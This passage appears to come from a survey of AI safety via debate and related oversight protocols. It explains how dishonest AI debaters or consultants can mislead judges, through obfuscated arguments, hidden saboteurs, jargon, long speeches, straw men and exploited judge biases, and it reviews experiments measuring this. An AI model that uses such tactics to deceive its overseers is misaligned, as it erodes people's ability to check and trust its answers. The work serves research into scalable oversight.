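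The law and science students made new claims about equally often under both instructions. Whichever goal they had, they were more likely than the first-years to ask for clarification, find out what their partner was committed to, and restate their partner's argument. This is evidence against the idea that a contest always makes arguers neglect each other. It doesn't show that training in argument caused the difference, because these students had chosen fields where argument matters, and universities had selected them. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to AI debaters, whose reward in training depends only on the verdict.

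Felton and Crowell did not measure whether anybody learned anything or reached a better conclusion. Their data on two of the moves that matter most for inquiry, building an argument together and withdrawing one's own, were too skewed to include in the statistical tests, so the study can't show whether seeking consensus encourages these moves.

Felton and Crowell review earlier studies with mixed results. In a 2015 study, adolescents who sought agreement revised their own arguments more often than those who tried to persuade. But Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz found in 2010 that undergraduates told to persuade showed more critical reasoning, and Thiebach and colleagues found in 2016 that people looking for common ground sometimes accepted ideas without examining them. Seeking consensus also differs from inquiry, because a pair told to agree has a reason to stop as soon as they do, even though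 an inquiry can conclude that nobody knows the answer.

### One person checking one model

A person can also question a single model without assuming it is cooperating. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when it is safe to accept the model's claim. In its main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement (for example, a speaker's two sessions must not overlap). She then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, she rejects the claim. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a one-in-20 chance of exposing the problem, whatever the model says.

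Each passed check counts as evidence. The organiser starts with a value of 1 and divides it by *q* after every pass, where *q* is the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check, allowing for her own mistakes. If a check done properly catches half of all false claims, and she does it properly at least 98 per cent of the time, *q* is 1 − (0.98 × 0.5), or 0.51. She accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. The risk stays below *δ* even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

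This guarantee can require many checks. For the schedule, *q* is 0.95 even if she makes no mistakes, so a 5 per cent risk requires 59 passed checks. She would do better to go through all 20 requirements once. Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose a false claim. For example, a quick random test of a matrix multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time. In a worked comparison, five such tests kept the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 per cent, against 6.2 per cent for a person who redid the whole multiplication. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product was also lower with the tests, at 91.1 per cent against 93.8. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people work, and with a lower assumed mental load, redoing the multiplication also met the 5 per cent target.

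The organiser can still ask the model to explain an entry or help her find suspicious ones, as she would in an inquiry. The answers can guide her later checks, but they don't count as evidence. The approach requires that claims be definitely true or false and that checks have a known chance of catching the false ones. Many questions in oversight, such as whether a research plan is wise, meet neither condition.

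### When a participant may not be cooperating

Defenders of debate can reply that inquiry assumes the cooperation that oversight is supposed to secure. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect an inquiry to be sound and complete only if the participants are honest and make every contribution the rules allow. They consider this a reasonable assumption because the participants share an aim. It is reasonable for a user who wants a good holiday, but less so for a model whose honesty is in doubt. Bowman's comparison of debate to a criminal trial rests on the same doubt about honesty.

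The two camps even use the word "soundness" differently. In a joint inquiry, soundness only has to hold when nobody cheats, whereas in the debate theorems it has to hold against one dishonest debater, as long as the opponent plays correctly.

It is also hard to train Bob to disclose what he knows. To reward him for disclosing that expedited passports can be late, the trainer has to know that Bob knows this, and a trainer with that much knowledge would hardly need Bob's help. Debate reduces this problem by giving Alice a reason to raise the fact herself, but this works only if she knows the fact and the judge sees why it matters.

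Advocates of joint inquiry would have to show that training can make a model disclose facts that count against its own answer, even when no other participant knows them. Experimenters could give the model such facts and count how many it discloses. In a harder test, one participant would secretly argue for a false answer while appearing to cooperate, and experimenters would measure how often the inquiry ends with that answer.

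Defenders of debate would have to show that rivals bring out the facts an honest inquiry would have found, within the number of speeches a judge can follow, and that debaters' tricks reduce judges' accuracy less than withheld facts would in an inquiry. Showing that debate beats a consultant with an assigned answer would not settle this, because such a consultant isn't trying to inquire. A better comparison would be with an inquiry that contains one hidden saboteur, since debate should have its advantage there.

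## Whether a false argument can always be answered

A contest rewards honesty only if the honest debater can refute a false argument before the debate ends. In the dispute over 1,024 numbers, Bob could always do this, because he could add up each half himself and see which total was wrong. For some arguments he has no such method, and he can be certain that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which of her steps is wrong.

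### The trick that survived

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. When the debates had no fixed structure, dishonest debaters had many tactics, including being vague, steering attention away from their weak points, and deliberately misinterpreting their opponents.

Barnes and Christiano answered most of these tactics with new rules. To stop debaters from evading a point, they made both sides list their claims and objections, then continued the debate on only one of them. They also changed the scoring to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a debater claims 99.99 per cent confidence in steps that each have a 98 per cent chance of being true. About 98 in 100 of those steps will be true, and each time the debater will look slightly better than an honest one who said 98. Under the new scoring rule, the overconfident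 debater loses more on the two false steps than it gains on the other 98.

"Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem" (2020) reports no rule that stops obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw the opponent can't feasibly locate. In the cases it describes, the debater who makes the argument can't locate the flaw either.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number like those used in encryption. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but no known method finds them in a feasible time. Alice claims that it has no such factors, and splits her claim in two: there are none below some number *X*, and none at or above it. Bob knows that at least one half is false. But if he could reliably say which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

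Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number is easy and factoring it is hard. His failure to find the mistake would then be weak evidence that there wasn't one. They saw no similar clue for the judge in physics. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

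A debater can build such an argument without knowing the right answer. They pick a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has either reached a claim that happens to be true, which is safe to defend, or collected enough false claims to support almost anything. They needn't assert anything they know to be false, apart from the answer itself, or distort what the opponent said, so a judge checking for lies and straw men would miss the tactic.

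Sound arguments were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. To favour the honest side on a single step, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure, which they consider unreasonable. Their worked examples show that people could make false arguments about ordinary physics that are hard to answer, without using cryptography. They don't report success rates, so their evidence doesn't show how often a trained model would find such arguments.

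### One false step among 1,024

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, her conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Neither debater knows which, so both see each step as about 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

If the judge has time to examine ten steps, she has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because Bob has to guess which half contains the flaw. He needs ten correct guesses in a row, so he reaches the false step in one debate in 1,024.

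Now suppose that all of Alice's steps are true and Bob is dishonest. He says that one of her steps must be wrong, though he can't say which. The judge examines ten steps and finds nothing wrong, but she would also find nothing wrong 99 times in 100 if one of the 1,024 steps were false. If she accepts arguments like this, false ones will win, and if she rejects them, true ones will lose. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false step, she would have to examine 973 of them. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can do that much checking could have both debaters write out their arguments and then check every step. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation but requires a similar amount of work, since Alice has to write out the whole argument.

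An honest expert can't always counter a false argument by giving a shorter argument for the right answer. Barnes and Christiano think that experts often know an answer through concepts and instincts built up over many examples. To convince a layperson, experts have to replace these with explicit steps, and the resulting argument can be very long and unlike the reasoning that led them to the answer. Their expertise may then not help them much to find a flaw in that argument. The same could apply to a language model that has learned patterns from far more data than any person has seen.

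### Paying for estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Suppose Alice says that Bali will be dry next month. Everyone agrees to count this as true if at least two of three weather stations usually record little rain in that month. All three do, so Alice is right. The debate then goes as follows.

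1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's claim is true. She receives a small opening payment, which is larger on average the more his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits her claim into three subclaims, one for each station.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the original claim. If it differs from his first estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
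4. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and Bob's estimate for that subclaim becomes the number in dispute. In a longer debate, she would now split the subclaim in turn.
5. In the last round, the judge checks the remaining subclaim directly, and Alice's payment depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the truth, again provided that she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, 1.5 in this example, so that a debater can't profit from an early lie that is exposed later. If Bob loses 1 for an error of 100 percentage points in the middle round, he loses 1.5 for the same error when the judge checks a station, and the opening round is worth at most 0.67.

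Suppose Bob lies at the start and gives Alice's claim only a 40 per cent chance of being true. This lowers her opening payment by 0.4 on average. If he then tells the truth about the stations, his estimate for the claim rises to 100 per cent, and he loses 0.6 for the 60-point difference. To stay consistent, he could lie about the stations too. The claim fails only if at least two stations fail, so a 60 per cent chance of failure means an average of at least 1.2 failures, or 0.4 per station. He therefore has to give at least one station a 40 per cent or higher chance of failing. Alice picks that station, the judge looks up its record, and Bob again loses 0.6, this time for a 40-point error at the higher stakes. Either way, he loses more than the 0.4 he saved.

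Now suppose that Alice is lying. She splits a false claim into eight subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the original claim is false and that each subclaim has a seven-in-eight chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, because he can also say that exactly one subclaim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says his estimate is too low, she gains one-eighth seven times out of eight and loses seven-eighths the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets no opening reward, since Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. Obfuscation now leaves Alice as badly off as Bob, because she can't tell which of his estimates are too low.

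Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do something similar against any dishonest strategy. He can find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, on average over many questions. Alice therefore earns most by answering nearly all questions correctly. The proof concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response to it.

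Bob's work is supposed to be comparable to Alice's, but the proven bound allows him to do much more. It contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With eight subclaims, this factor is about 17 million. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the right answers at intermediate steps, so nobody could carry out the construction for a hard question. It shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but relies on training to find him.

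### When the answer depends on one step

Honest Alice won her payments in the weather example because Bob couldn't make her claim look doubtful without badly misjudging at least one station. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. They measure it with a number, *ρ* (rho), which also sets how fast the stakes rise. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

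"Do most published trials find that this drug works?" is a stable question if two-thirds of them do. Its *ρ* is about 4, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each trial gives at most about a 4 per cent chance of error in the answer. "Is this 100-step proof valid?" is unstable, because one wrong step makes the whole proof invalid. Its *ρ* is 100. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1 per cent chance of error but the proof is certain to be invalid.

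The original version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit three of the six authors with finding and fixing the error.

When stability fails, an honest Alice can lose, though a dishonest Alice still can't benefit. Bob can call her 100-step proof invalid while giving each step a 99 per cent chance of being right, which is only one percentage point too low. The protocol can't distinguish this from an honest Bob's doubts about an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both. Buhl and colleagues describe the result as no answer rather than a false one, so they treat stability as a condition for debate to be useful, not for it to be safe.

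When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but replied that it doesn't handle the examples from 2020. She thinks the difficulty was always to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, since rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is easy. She is right that the protocol doesn't do this for arguments where every step has to hold, but it does add a way to accept a large class of other arguments, even when nobody can check all their subclaims.

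How much that helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledges that her honest debaters might have found more arguments that were stable by relying on several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving favour the same approach but ask whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. For example, three travel websites might all have copied their rainfall figures from one weather station.

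AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret the question before offering any evidence, and a mistake there can ruin everything that follows. If Alice has the wrong month, adding more weather stations won't help. The theorems assume that both debaters already know these points, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

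### Random checks instead of estimates

The protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same stable problems without asking Bob for probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. As in the example of the 99 papers, Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, or pick a subclaim at random. He measures the sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which equals *ρ*. His random choice favors the subclaims that matter more to the conclusion. Alice then splits the chosen subclaim, and this continues until the judge can check the one that remains.

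In the weather example, suppose Alice says that all three stations record little rain, but Bali is wet. At least two of her three answers must be false, so a randomly picked answer has at least a two-in-three chance of being false, which is 1/*ρ* because *ρ* is 1.5. In general, if Alice's first claim is false, each round that starts with a false claim has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim. After *d* rounds, the judge catches her with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

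If *ρ* is 4 and the debate has five rounds, a single debate has a one in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, and the debaters would have to repeat it about 3,070 times to have a 95 per cent chance. An honest Alice wins every repetition. A full check would take far more work, covering about 9.5 billion subclaims if each claim had 99.

The advantage disappears for the argument with 1,024 steps. If Alice keeps halving it and both halves must be true, *ρ* is 2 and there are ten rounds, so the chance of catching the false step is again one in 1,024, the same as when Bob guessed. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short or robust enough for a random search to find its flaw. Li and colleagues state this idea precisely and give a lower bound on the number of checks that black-box protocols need. In the example with *ρ* of 4 and five rounds,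 a judge who wants to be right 95 per cent of the time needs at least 922 checks, even if she can see the entire argument and an honest Bob helps her.

Li and colleagues provide a guarantee for every question, which is stronger than one that holds on average. Under prover-estimator debate, which has only the average guarantee, Alice could be right on 99 questions in 100 and still be wrong whenever someone asked about the safety of a drug, and these might be the questions that matter most. The new protocol lets Bob expose a false answer to any single question, given enough repetitions.

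Honest play is also a *dominant strategy* in the new protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities have to suit the Alice he is facing, so a trainer would need to keep retraining him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for every update to Alice. Irving, answering a question about this earlier protocol, said that it fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob or a very different model, since Bob needs to know what she knows. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob uses the same method against every opponent. It works even if Alice knows exactly where the flaw is, because she can't predict which subclaim he will pick. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but they haven't tested this.

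### Who has to prove what

In a persuasion dialogue, a doubter can ask "why?" without making any claim of their own. In recursive debate, where debaters keep narrowing the dispute, Bob had to do more, because he lost if he couldn't lead the judge to the flaw. The newer protocols move most of this burden to Alice.

| Protocol | What Alice has to do | What Bob has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Give subclaims that support her answer | Find a false subclaim |
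| Prover-estimator debate | Give a stable argument and show where Bob's estimates are wrong | Say how likely each subclaim is, and stay consistent |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Give a stable argument and answer every subclaim correctly | Calculate how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, then pick one at random |

In prover-estimator debate, Bob is penalized for every estimate that turns out to be wrong, but he no longer has to give reasons for his doubts. AISI notes that the protocol drops counterarguments, and would like a version that restores them. Without them, Bob can't set up a straw man, but he also can't tell the judge why a subclaim is doubtful, as he could when he and Alice were arguing about passports. Since he contributes only numbers, the question of how charitably he should read Alice hardly arises.

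Alice now has to find an argument that would still hold despite several mistakes. Some truths may have no such argument, so she could be right and know why, yet still fail. This requirement suits questions that people settle by weighing evidence better than questions that they settle by proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

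### What the protocols still assume

Both protocols assume that an honest Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and that everyone can see how the subclaims bear on the main claim. In Li and colleagues' version, people agree in advance on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote, and the judge must be able to tell whether a split is valid. If Alice cites three weather stations on the wrong island, her evidence will pass all of Bob's random checks, but her conclusion will still be unsupported. Someone has to notice that the stations are irrelevant, which requires the kind of interpretation that the protocols otherwise leave out.

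The judge's errors are another weakness. A reader of the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if people always considered pleasant claims likely and unpleasant ones unlikely. Since Alice writes the subclaims, she could choose ones that exploit this bias. Irving agreed that systematic error is a major problem and said some protocols might be robust to certain kinds. None of the theorems described here solves this problem.

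Neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained any models. Brown-Cohen and Irving call the design of a training set-up the biggest empirical question, and think the protocol as written may be too restrictive to train on directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest practical substitutes, such as taking Bob's estimates from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false", or from asking it the same question several times.

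Irving says earlier experiments with AI debate provide little evidence about obfuscation because they were too weak to detect it. Barnes would like studies with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question, and would count debate as a success only if it gave the right answer very reliably, not just more often than a baseline. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem, and the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest one would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like.

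## Whether judges favour the true side

Every protocol described so far needs a judge who tends to pick the right side. The theorems assume such a judge, so experiments have to show whether real judges come close. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers, have language models debate them before a person or a weaker model, and count how often the judge picks the true answer. In most of these experiments, the debaters have been instructed to debate but not trained to do it.

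### Early experiments and the hidden text

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of hard comprehension questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. Results improved when only the debaters, and not the judge, could read the passage. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges in this setup were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

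*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, used the same arrangement with language models as debaters. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for rival answers to a question about it. A judge who had never seen the story chose between the answers. Debate helped both people and weaker models judge, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. People judged better than models under every protocol.

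A judge who can't see the passage lacks information that a debater can easily supply. If the question is whether a character boarded a ship, the judge starts at 50 per cent, and the honest debater only has to report the sentence in which the character stays on shore. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the gain came from supplying evidence rather than checking arguments. Someone who oversees a capable AI system often has the opposite problem. She may have the whole program or proof in front of her and still be unable to tell whether it works.

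In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, weaker models judged debates between stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently produce more accurate answers than the judge did alone. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

Other work suggests that early successes may not last as models improve. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code, and rated the players' strength on the Elo scale used in chess. At a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system being overseen, debate had the highest success rate, but every game's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger. *Confirmation bias*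 (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. It finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

### Measuring whether truth pays

Most of these studies compared debate with a consultant who had to defend a false answer half the time. A judge who believes whatever the consultant says will be right half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that debate beats this baseline as long as judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one side, which is wrong half the time. Beating this baseline doesn't show that debate is better than other kinds of oversight.

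Letting the consultant choose its own answer creates a different problem, because the judge can then be accurate without supervising anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge always believes the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90 per cent of a sample of school mathematics problems, so its judge would be right just as often. But the protocol would do nothing to discourage a later model from lying.

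They therefore measure the arguer's incentive instead of the judge's accuracy. Their *agent score difference* (ASD) is the score a model would earn by arguing for the true answer, minus the score it would earn by arguing for the false one:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability she gives to the false answer after a model argues for that one. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A model arguing for the false answer still convinces her more often than not, but a model that learned from her verdicts would do better to argue for the true one. If she always believed the model, both probabilities would be 1 and the difference would be zero.

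The two probabilities add up to 1.4 because they come from separate conversations, one in which the traveller hears a case for Bali and one in which she hears a case for Alaska. In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, she reads the same transcript whichever copy is truthful, so the probabilities must add up to 1. If she gives the true answer 0.8, she gives the false one 0.2, and the ASD is about 1.39. For this kind of debate, the ASD carries the same information as the judge's accuracy. For consultancy it doesn't, so comparing judge accuracy can mislead about which protocol gives models more reason to be honest.

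Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The arguing models were stronger, and some also had a calculator. In practice, the researchers replaced the logarithmic scoring rule, because a logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to answer alone, and worse than showing the judge a single argument without any conversation. The researchers suspect that talking to a consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The trial was small and used one rather weak judge. The dishonest models were also following instructions to lie, and a model that lied for its own advantage might do it better.

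*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* finds a similar weakness in consultancy, using a more elaborate version of the 2018 experiment. The experimenters varied how hard the agents optimised by having them pick at random from a larger or smaller share of their best moves. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate held steady. But debate was barely more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over random sets of visible pixels. When the experimenters trained the judge on the agents' play, consultancy did about as well as debate. The opponent seems mainly to have stopped agents from exploiting quirks in the judge, which is useful but is not the mechanism the complexity theorems describe.

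### People who start with the wrong belief

A judge often has an opinion before the debate begins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate corrects people whose opinion is wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, in one pair about supersonic airliners, the true statement is that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it was about exploratory research. Someone who thinks these airliners never existed will probably believe the false statement.

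Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words. The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. In the basic experiment, participants chose a statement, read a debate about it, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Participants who questioned a consultant instead showed no real change in accuracy (51.3 to 48.8 per cent), although they became more confident.

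The gain from debate is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. This group's accuracy happened to start well below half, while the consultancy group's started slightly above it, so part of the gain may just be a return to the average. With only 92 people, the final accuracy also has a margin of error of about ten points, so on its own it isn't clearly better than guessing.

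The evidence is firmer when it includes people from another experiment who read a debate before discussing it in groups. Across both sets, 61.3 per cent were right after reading the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 per cent were right. An overseer could therefore act only on confident verdicts, but few would remain. A threshold of 85 kept only 28 per cent of the verdicts, and 75 per cent of those were right.

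Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different but related statement from the one they had seen debated. If the debate had changed their general belief about supersonic aircraft, they should have done better on these questions too. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues had studied prior beliefs in 2025, using controversial claims and judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. They too found that debate beat consultancy, though people gained less than in the newer study. Each participant judged more than one debate, so what they read in one could affect how they judged the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant a single debate.

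### When the judge is a model

The same debates helped model judges much less. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be chance. Three small open models all became less accurate, with the largest drop in Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably met the relevant facts in training. If so, the stronger judges could get little new information from a debate, while one debater was always arguing for something false.

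The researchers also told some model judges to hold a false belief, in imitation of a mistaken person. Debate corrected some of these judges. Half the copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro were told to hold the true belief and half the false one, and their overall accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 held more firmly to its assigned belief, and accuracy among its copies with the false belief fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told to answer from their assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its answer may have been playing its assigned role.

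Elasky and colleagues found larger gains with model judges when they compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, which has no critic. The proposer wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. This judge could see the whole problem and the whole answer.

The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score, even if most of the answers are right. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and by how many points the judge's score changed when debate replaced consultancy.

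| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

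The gains are real but depend on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also checks what the critic says. If the critic objects that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge has to trace what the program does with an empty list to find out whether the objection is correct. Just noting the disagreement gives it no better grounds for its verdict. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs gained, since Qwen3-4B trailed its debater by 13 points, more than Qwen3.5-35B trailed its own, and debate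 didn't help it.

Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the study can't show which matters more. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, and the conditions were drawn from the same five pairs they are meant to explain. Elasky and colleagues therefore offer them as a hypothesis. A developer could test it before using debate by measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

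Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. The rate of such approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. If the verdicts are to serve as rewards, wrongful approval is the better error to reduce, because teaching a model to repeat faulty work is worse than missing a chance to reinforce good work.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable, so Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single independent critique would work as well with fewer resources. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues likewise found no significant effect from extra turns. These results seem to conflict with the idea that truth emerges as the debaters answer each other, but they may reflect the choice of tasks. One counterexample is enough to show that a program is faulty, whereas theory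 predicts that long debates help only on harder kinds of problem. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, which used trained debaters, an extra turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

### Jargon, long speeches and straw men

Debaters can also influence a judge by how they present their arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then had a model rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. Each version used a different technique: greater length, technical jargon, anchoring (people's tendency to stick with what they heard first) or logical fallacies.

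The manipulated side was right in some debates and wrong in others, so the experiment could separate the effect of style from the effect of truth. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer. On average, the styles increased the share of verdicts for the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

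The fallacy condition is the one that bears on how debaters treat their opponents, because its seven fallacies included straw men, along with others such as hasty generalisations and false dilemmas. Fallacies moved verdicts by 7.1 points, but the confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so the true effect could be a large advantage, no advantage or a slight disadvantage for the side that used them. The study did not measure straw men separately, so we cannot tell from it whether misrepresenting an opponent wins debates.

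None of the other three styles had a significant effect on its own either, so only the pooled result is reliable. Estimates for the three ranged from 7.2 points for jargon to 11.1 for long speeches, and the study found no sign that the four effects differed.

That result comes from debates selected to produce it. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, which passed only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Liu and colleagues regenerated the debates that failed until they passed. Without this selection, a debater that used jargon would probably gain less. But training also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so a trained debater might end up giving similar speeches.

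A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the manipulation. Liu and colleagues changed only one side's speeches and kept the other side's from the original debate. If the new version of Alice's speech contained a straw man, Bob's reply still addressed the old version. The case for debate is that Bob will expose such tricks, but here he had no chance to, so the study measures how judges react to tricks that nobody points out.

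Participants who spotted the tricks for themselves seem to have resisted them better. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, which suggests that they favoured the first speaker. Earlier work had found the opposite bias, towards the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues used simultaneous speeches. The difference between the two figures may also reflect the stories used. Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order in every version of a story, so the true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The innocent suspects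 may have looked guiltier in one pair of stories than in the other.

Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for others, though they may already have been more careful readers. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that asks about the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. Nobody has yet tested whether this would help.

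### Why the results disagree

The results for model judges seem to conflict. Three of the five judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues improved substantially, but most of those in the study by Carro and colleagues did not. Part of the reason is that a judge can check an objection to a program against the program itself, but can check two accounts of aviation policy only against its own memory. The protocols also differed. A critic who is free to agree can confirm a correct answer, whereas in assigned-side debate somebody always disputes it.

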